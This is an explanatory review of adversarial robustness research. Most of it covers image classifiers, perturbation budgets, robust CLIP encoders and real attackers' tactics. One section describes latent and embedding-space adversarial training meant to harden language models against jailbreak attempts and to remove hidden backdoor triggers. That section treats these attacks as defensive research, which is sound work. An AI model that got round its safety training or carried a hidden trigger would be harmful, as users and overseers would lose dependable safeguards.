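Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict in practice. If any two images from different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their $\varepsilon$-balls can't overlap, so some classifier gives the right answer everywhere in every ball. On CIFAR-10, they found that the closest training images with different labels were about 0.21 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times $2\varepsilon = 0.063$. The other image datasets they measured also met the condition. They concluded that the accuracy gap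 comes from training methods that don't find smooth enough functions or that generalise poorly, and found that adding dropout, a standard regulariser that switches off random units during training, reduced the gap.

The existence claim is true of any finite set of images that passes the test, but the measurement is weaker evidence about new images than it looks. Samples from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass too, even though no classifier for that distribution is both highly accurate and robust. Two examples from opposite classes are within $2\varepsilon = 0.4$ of each other only if all 900 weak features differ by at most 0.4. Each feature does so with a probability of 22%, so all of them do with a probability of about $10^{-590}$, and any sample anyone could collect would look well separated. In high dimensions, sampled points are far apart almost regardless of how the underlying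 classes overlap.

Human vision is a better reason to expect that accuracy and robustness can coexist on photographs, because people recognise the great majority of perturbed images. The remaining question is what share they recognise at an epsilon of 8/255.

### A forecast that levels off near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more scale can take CIFAR-10. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data of different quality, and fitted scaling laws to the results. Such a law typically writes the loss as

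$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments. More weights and more data shrink the last two terms, but $E$ remains. The best mix of $N$ and $D$ for a given amount of computation also follows from the fit.

Earlier record holders were far from that best mix. Bartoldson and colleagues changed the mix and beat the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less at inference. Their WideResNet-82-8, with 71.59% robust accuracy, is the leaderboard entry that fits this description. A network's computation grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so this one needs about $\tfrac{82}{70} \times \tfrac14 \approx 29\%$ as much as a WideResNet-70-16.

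They forecast that with further scaling, robust accuracy would rise slowly and then level off at about 90%, and they judged it impractical to come near this limit by scaling alone. Of their own two networks, the WideResNet-94-16 needs about 4.6 times as much computation per image as the WideResNet-82-8 and scores 2.1 points higher. If every further factor of 4.6 brought another 2.1 points, going from 73.7% to 90% would take about 100,000 times the computation. This is a rough extrapolation from only two networks, and the diminishing returns in the fitted law would make the factor larger still.

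To interpret the limit, they showed people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, and attributed this to attacks that had changed what the picture shows. For instance, a perturbation within the ball can make a blurry 32 × 32 cat look more like a dog. The network is wrong on about 26% of attacked images, so if human accuracy is 90%, up to two in five of the network's failures are on images that people no longer give the original label.

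A perturbation within 8/255 may change the true class of a tenth of CIFAR-10 images. If so, a network that scored 100% on the leaderboard would have to disagree with people about those images. The human study was small, though, and people also misread some of the original thumbnails, so the share of images that the attack really changed is uncertain. Even if it is a tenth, the best network still scores about 16 points below people.

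Later results haven't seriously tested the forecast. No newer CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard has passed 73.71%, which fits the forecast of slow growth, but nobody seems to have submitted a much larger network either. On ImageNet, the 11-point jump from training on a billion captioned images shows that scale could still bring large gains there in 2024. That doesn't contradict a law fitted to CIFAR-10, where networks were already close to the flat part of the curve.

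### Attacks outside the training budget

Every score above was measured with the same norm and $\varepsilon$ used in training. An ℓ∞ guarantee at 8/255 covers all ℓ2 perturbations only if they are shorter than 0.031, since a longer one could change a single pixel value by its whole length and exceed the ℓ∞ limit. The leaderboard's ℓ2 budget is 0.5, about sixteen times as large. Any robustness to ℓ2 perturbations between those two sizes is a by-product of ℓ∞ training and has to be measured separately.

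Training against ℓ∞ attacks can also make networks substantially more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, changed the training recipe and replaced the first layer of several networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. They still trained with ℓ∞ attacks, but robustness to unseen ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks improved even more than robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* likewise reports record ImageNet results in all three norms, with gains of 14.2 points for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, ran attacks in the same three norms on ten CIFAR-10 models from the ℓ∞ leaderboard, on the grounds that testing in a single norm can hide a model's worst failures.

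A network can also be trained against several norms at once. At each attack step, Maini and colleagues computed the best step under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 and kept whichever raised the loss most. On CIFAR-10, their network classified 47.0% of images correctly when an attacker could use any of the three norms, with perturbation limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Earlier methods had reached 40.6%.

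Larger balls are harder even for the norm used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, keeps most of its accuracy up to that value and loses it sharply just beyond. On CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for an 18-layer architecture with ten-step PGD training at four budgets:

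| ε | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 47.0 | 33.3 | 22.3 | 11.5 |

The last figure is barely above the 10% that a network gets by giving every image the same label. Part of this decline is unavoidable if larger perturbations change the true class more often.

Adversarially trained networks can still fail on natural changes to an image. Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog changes most pixels by far more than the 8/255 allowed in training, so the training objective doesn't cover it. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur.

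### Robust image encoders for vision-language models

Many systems that answer questions about pictures reuse the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place images and their captions close together in one vector space. An attacker who can disrupt this encoder can therefore disrupt every system built on it.

CLIP was trained on an enormous dataset, but its encoder still isn't robust. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the set of images that CLIP scores as a very close match to a given caption. For a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom", the estimate was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave much the same result.

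Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, adapted adversarial training to this encoder. Their method, FARE, starts from the original encoder $\phi_0$ and fine-tunes a copy $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the image's vector farthest from where the original encoder put it, and training moves the vector back toward that point. The attack is untargeted because it can move the vector in any direction, and it needs no labels. The new encoder's output stays close to the old one's on unmodified images, so developers can swap the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest.

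The objective suits the way CLIP classifies images. CLIP compares the image's vector with one vector per class name and picks the most similar. If all vectors have length 1, moving the image's vector by a distance $r$ changes each similarity by at most $r$, so the prediction can't change if the top class leads every other class by more than $2r$. But the differences are often small. Salvatore and colleagues report similarities of about 0.3 between a photograph and a matching caption and 0.25 between white noise and the same caption, so $r$ has to be very small for this bound to guarantee much.

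Schlarmann and colleagues tested the original CLIP encoder and the FARE encoder inside two open vision-language models, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. Attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 ruined most answers and captions when the models used the original encoder. The models kept much of their performance under attack with FARE, but did somewhat worse on unmodified images. An earlier method, which fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet's class labels, reduced performance on unmodified images more in other tasks, probably because it trained the encoder to keep only the information that separates those classes.

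Undefended open models were still easy to disturb in 2025. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on the images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision and scored the models' answers to questions about the pictures. Llama was less accurate without an attack but lost less accuracy under one, especially at larger $\varepsilon$. They take this as a sign that robustness doesn't simply follow ordinary performance. But a model with a smaller drop can still be less accurate under attack. For example, a model that falls from 60% to 45% loses half as much as one that falls from 80% to 50%, but ends up 5 points lower. PGD may also work less well on one architecture, as the re-tests of image defences showed.

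### Moving the ball inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. An $\varepsilon$-ball around a token has no natural meaning because tokens are numbered arbitrarily, and token 5,001 need not resemble token 5,000. We can measure distance by counting the changed tokens, but a small distance no longer guarantees that the correct answer stays the same. For example, "the patient has no allergies" and "the patient has nut allergies" differ by one word.

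Gradient ascent doesn't fit either, because tokens are discrete and there are no values between them for a small step to reach. Exhaustive search is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are almost 200 billion ways to replace two tokens in a 20-token prompt.

Inside the model, however, everything is continuous. The first layer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and later layers turn those into further vectors, the hidden activations. Training can put the ball there. Let $h(x)$ be the vectors at some layer for a prompt $x$, and let $g$ be the rest of the model. The min-max problem becomes

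$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

PGD works on these vectors as it does on pixels, but most perturbed vectors correspond to no text. The ball may also leave out states that some prompts produce, particularly if the attacker adds tokens instead of changing them. A small loss in this ball therefore does not guarantee a small loss on text, and experiments are needed to show whether the training helps against real prompts.

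Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the untargeted form above to hidden activations in image classification, text classification and text generation. Compared with perturbing the pixels or embeddings, this usually improved both performance on ordinary data and robustness to kinds of failure that the training hadn't included. They attacked deeper layers because the model represents more abstract concepts there, so a small change can correspond to many different inputs.

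In text generation, the easiest way for an untargeted attack to raise the loss is often to make the model produce nonsense, since nearly every possible string of words is a wrong reply. Nonsense isn't the failure developers worry about most, so *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) uses a targeted attack instead. The inner step searches for a change in the activations that makes one specific harmful reply likely. The outer step trains the model to refuse under that change, and the same training run includes ordinary prompts to keep the model useful.

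They reported that their method made models better at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for adversarial text during training, and that it needed orders of magnitude less computation. It also helped remove backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a secret trigger, even though the developers didn't know the trigger. A targeted attack makes sense here because the developers wanted to prevent particular replies rather than every change in wording.

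Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, put the epsilon ball around the token embeddings. They trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion weights, then tested them with attacks made of real text. The models became substantially more robust to these attacks, so training on vectors that match no text carries over to text to some extent. They also checked how the models answered harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would look perfectly robust.

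The carry-over is only partial. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combined the two kinds of training by rewording harmful requests and then perturbing the embeddings of the reworded text. The paper counted a defence as failing on a request if any of the attacks it tested succeeded, as AutoAttack does for images. By that measure, earlier defences failed on more than half of the requests, and MixAT failed on fewer than a fifth.

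## Studies of human perception and of attacks on deployed systems

Nearly every robust accuracy figure so far assumes an attacker who receives an ordinary image and may change it only within a small ball around it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and they didn't find a convincing example.

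### What real attackers can change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by how much freedom they have:

| What the attacker has to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change to a given input that nobody can detect | None found |
| Preserve the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce any input that doesn't look suspicious | Wearing a disguise past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
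| Deliver some message or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with obvious cropping, so the pirate has no reason to stay inside an ε-ball. Spammers often create images from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. The most common example in defence papers is a stop sign altered slightly to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

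The norms also measure visibility poorly. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it is a large perturbation in every norm. To show what the ball leaves out, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only background pixels, by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to zero, although a person could still read the digits. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries. Both attacks go far outside the ball, so they don't contradict the network's robust accuracy.

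An attacker can also leave the image alone and wait for an ordinary error. Adversarial training often makes this easier, because it tends to lower ordinary accuracy. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attackers show up. If a share $q$ of all inputs comes from an attacker who runs PGD within the ball, Mądry and colleagues' ordinary and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks are equally accurate when

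$$95.2(1-q) + 3.5q = 87.3(1-q) + 45.8q$$

which gives $q \approx 0.16$. Below that share, the ordinary network makes fewer errors overall. The calculation treats all errors as equally costly, which they seldom are. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, adds a separate view in favour of weighing models in this way. He argues that the number of possible errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat one.

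By contrast, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers give attackers too much power, such as the ability to bypass any defence outside the model. In practice, a model is a small component of a larger system. A social media site, for example, might ban a user after one prohibited upload, which would end a search that needs hundreds of queries. The usual threat model limits the size of the change too strictly, but it also assumes that the attacker knows too much and can try too many things.

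### What the ball is still good for

One reply is that the ball is a minimal test. If no perturbation in the ball changes an image's true class, an attacker who only has to preserve the image's content can use any of them. Robust accuracy in the ball is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against this attacker. A model with low robust accuracy is vulnerable to this attacker too, but high robust accuracy is little evidence that a model withstands cropping or added lines. The argument is weaker where perturbations in the ball do change the true class, which the human check in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study suggests happens for about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images.

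The ball also lets two laboratories test different networks on exactly the same set of allowed inputs. Gilmer and colleagues describe it as a way to propagate labels. If a photograph shows a cat, every point near it gets the label "cat" without anyone having to look. On small networks, a solver can check the whole set because the limits on each pixel are linear constraints, whereas nobody knows how to write "still looks like a cat" as linear constraints.

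Gilmer and colleagues write that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem where evaluation would be easy, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 this hadn't happened, because the best methods trained directly on the test criterion. Evaluation wasn't easy on large networks either, as the many broken defences showed.

In later work, robustness from ℓ∞ training has carried over to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but not to fog. A better score within the epsilon ball is therefore reasonable evidence of robustness to other small perturbations, but weak evidence of robustness to larger changes such as re-filming a boxing match.

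### People who see an image for a moment

The case for using an epsilon ball depends on people being unaffected by changes inside it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations made for networks can also mislead people. They couldn't compute gradients through a human brain, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They optimised each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network an extra first layer that blurs the outer parts of the image as the human eye does. The ℓ∞ limit was 32 levels out of 255, which is four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget and large enough for people to notice.

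The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Some images had a perturbation towards the wrong answer. Others, as a control, had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down, which was equally strong but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

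Most participants were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the controls: 22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and group sizes, so the data are probably the same. The 95% confidence interval for the average increase in errors was 4 to 9 percentage points. The standardised effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.66, so the increase was about two thirds of a standard deviation.

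Extra errors alone could mean that the perturbation hid part of the animal. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed images for which both buttons were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session on cats and dogs. If the perturbation only spoiled the picture, participants should choose "dog" half the time. In all three groups, participants chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time. This bias was significant for quick answers but not for slow ones.

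They concluded that the images fool people only under time pressure, and suggested that feedback connections in the brain protect people who can look for longer. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time on the cat and dog images. The error rate was 13.5% on adversarial images and 8.9% on controls, so some of the effect persists without a time limit. They acknowledge that perturbations of this size may obscure the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, which would explain part of the difference without any deeper similarity between people and networks.

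### Small shifts in preference

To rule out that explanation, Veerabadran and colleagues ran three more experiments with no time limit and perturbations of only 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The last column gives how far their choices exceeded the 50% expected from guessing:

| The two versions | Participants | Excess over 50% (95% interval) |
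|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards the photograph's own class, and away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards one wrong class, and towards a different wrong class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The comparison between two wrong classes is the most convincing. For example, one version of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants' choices changed with the class they were asked about, so the perturbations must have carried some information about the classes. If people had preferred the sharper picture, they would have chosen the same one for either question. The question is odd, though, and participants may have interpreted it in different ways.

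Even perturbations of two levels had a reliable effect on people, who chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time. This is the rate expected if the perturbation determined 4% of their choices and they guessed on the rest. On the same kind of choice, a network that was not used to make the images selected the favoured version 85.3% of the time, which corresponds to the perturbation determining 71% of choices. The effect on people was small, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2, and measuring it took hundreds of participants.

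Someone who picks one image of an omelette as more cat-like than another still sees an omelette, so a shift in preference isn't a misclassification. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, the participants made few errors, even with perturbations of 16 levels. A network under attack gives the wrong answer, often with high confidence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found on handwritten digits. These experiments therefore show that people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, but not that people share the networks' weakness.

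Studies of other kinds of adversarial image disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often guess which label a machine will give, even for pictures that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and found that agreement fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answers. Many of these images aren't slight alterations of photographs, so the dispute is less relevant to the ε-ball than Veerabadran and colleagues' results.

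### Fragile patterns that carry information

Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* gives more direct evidence that an attack can use such patterns. For each training image, the researchers chose a class $t$ at random, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as $t$, and labelled the result $t$. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", although it still looked like a dog to people. They trained a new network in the ordinary way on these images alone, then tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

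The new network classified the unmodified photographs with good accuracy. It can't have learned to do this from the visible objects, because a dog was as likely to be labelled "ship" as "cat". Only the perturbations had a consistent relation to the labels. If training on the perturbations helps a network recognise real cats, the patterns in the "cat" perturbations must also occur in photographs of real cats.

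An even harder version of the experiment for the new network chooses $t$ by a fixed rule instead of at random, for example that every dog becomes a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would classify real dogs as cats. To classify them correctly, it has to rely on the perturbations, even though the shapes consistently point to the wrong answer.

The paper calls such patterns useful, non-robust features. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f(x)$ is useful if

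$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

that is, if it agrees with the label on average. It is non-robust if an attacker's small perturbations can remove or reverse that agreement. The 900 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example behave in exactly this way. Ordinary training makes no distinction between fragile and robust features, since either kind lowers the loss. This also offers an explanation for transfer, because two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same fragile patterns.

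The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set, without attacks, produced a network with good accuracy under attack, so changing the data alone was enough to make a network more robust.

These experiments show that useful fragile patterns exist and that attacks exploit them, but not that every adversarial example works this way. The paper notes that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use such patterns, and a network trained on those learns nothing that helps with normal images. The results don't conflict with the linear explanation, which concerns the way many small changes add up to a large effect, while this one concerns why the network gives weight to those changes at all.

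### The dimension of what a network accepts

The geometric account that Salvatore and colleagues propose depends on how they measured the dimension of a network's classes. They start from random noise and climb the gradient of one class's probability until the network is more than 90% confident. Repeating this many times gives a sample of the inputs that the network confidently assigns to the class. They then measure the sample's variance $\lambda_j$ along each of its principal directions and calculate the participation ratio:

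$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, $d$ is 10. If one of the ten has a variance of 9 and the others have a variance of 1, $d$ falls to $18^2/90 = 3.6$. This measure gives about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for natural photographs of one class. A different estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The two methods give different figures for the network, but both show a very large gap between it and the photographs.

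Even the most robust of the 18 networks they compared had participation ratios of around 250, and most of their samples still looked like noise. A few classes with unusually low dimensions were exceptions. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the sample for "deer" had a participation ratio of 80, and people can recognise a deer in it. Salvatore and colleagues found that lower dimension correlated with higher robust accuracy on ImageNet too.

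They conclude that networks can't become fully robust until these dimensions fall. The correlation fits that view, but it would also appear if adversarial training lowered the dimension and raised robust accuracy through separate mechanisms. The correlation is also loose. One network became much more robust, with 43% robust accuracy, while the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016, which means some classes still filled nearly the whole space.

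The sampling method makes cause and effect harder to separate. If a tiny change makes a network confident, the search stops almost where it began, and the sample is still mostly the original noise. Noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, so the measured dimension will be close to 3,072. The high dimension may therefore result from the network's sensitivity to small changes rather than cause it. The 90% threshold also affects the networks differently. Robust networks rarely reach it even on photographs they classify correctly, so their samples contain only inputs more extreme than ordinary photographs.

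Salvatore and colleagues' calculation with ellipsoids doesn't settle the question, because a network's classes can have any shape. A better test would be to lower the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and see whether robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks was trained this way. The comparison also left out networks that mask their gradients, and the search failed for two combinations of network and class.

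### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority. Their evidence includes 100 phishing pages that they describe as evasive and entries from a 2021 anti-phishing contest. Of these two sources, only the pages are evidence about criminals, because the contest invited people to evade a detector. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues couldn't identify any real attacker who computed gradients.

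Even if the 100 pages were a random sample and none of them involved a gradient, up to about 3% of all such pages still could, at 95% confidence. The sample is much better evidence that simple tricks often work than that attackers never use gradients.

For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it relied on Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than an independent search. It also gives reasons to expect little use of gradients in this field: outsiders can't see the model's weights, the system isn't built to answer their queries, and its measurements of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them as freely as pixels.

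*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases that others had described as real attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It separates malicious attacks from academic tests, some of which were run on production systems. In one evasion case, thieves stole money through a government tax system. According to MITRE's record, they bought photographs of faces, turned them into video and used it to pass a face-recognition check. In another case, called "good strings", security researchers got malware past a commercial detector by adding text from a harmless program. Neither attack was limited to a small ball around a given input, and only the tax theft was a crime.

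*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients against a deployed system to choose which parts of a file to change. It also considers an attacker without gradients, who would try random changes and keep the best one. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries for attacks without gradients, but reports that these attacks work less well on real cloud services. It attributes the gap to common mistakes in how researchers test them.

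*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) drew on interviews with 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to protect their machine-learning systems, detect attacks on them or respond. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that companies that had faced threats, or expected to become targets, had put more defences in place. Practitioners were concerned about leaks of business information and bias in their models as well as evasion.

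Grosse and colleagues also found that prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how practitioners saw the threat. Survey answers therefore depend partly on what respondents know to look for, and they can't include attacks that nobody noticed. Companies may also keep quiet about attacks they notice. Evasion is especially easy to miss because a successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake. A spam filter's owner learns that a message got through only if someone reports it, and even then may not be able to tell from the message whether its sender computed a gradient.
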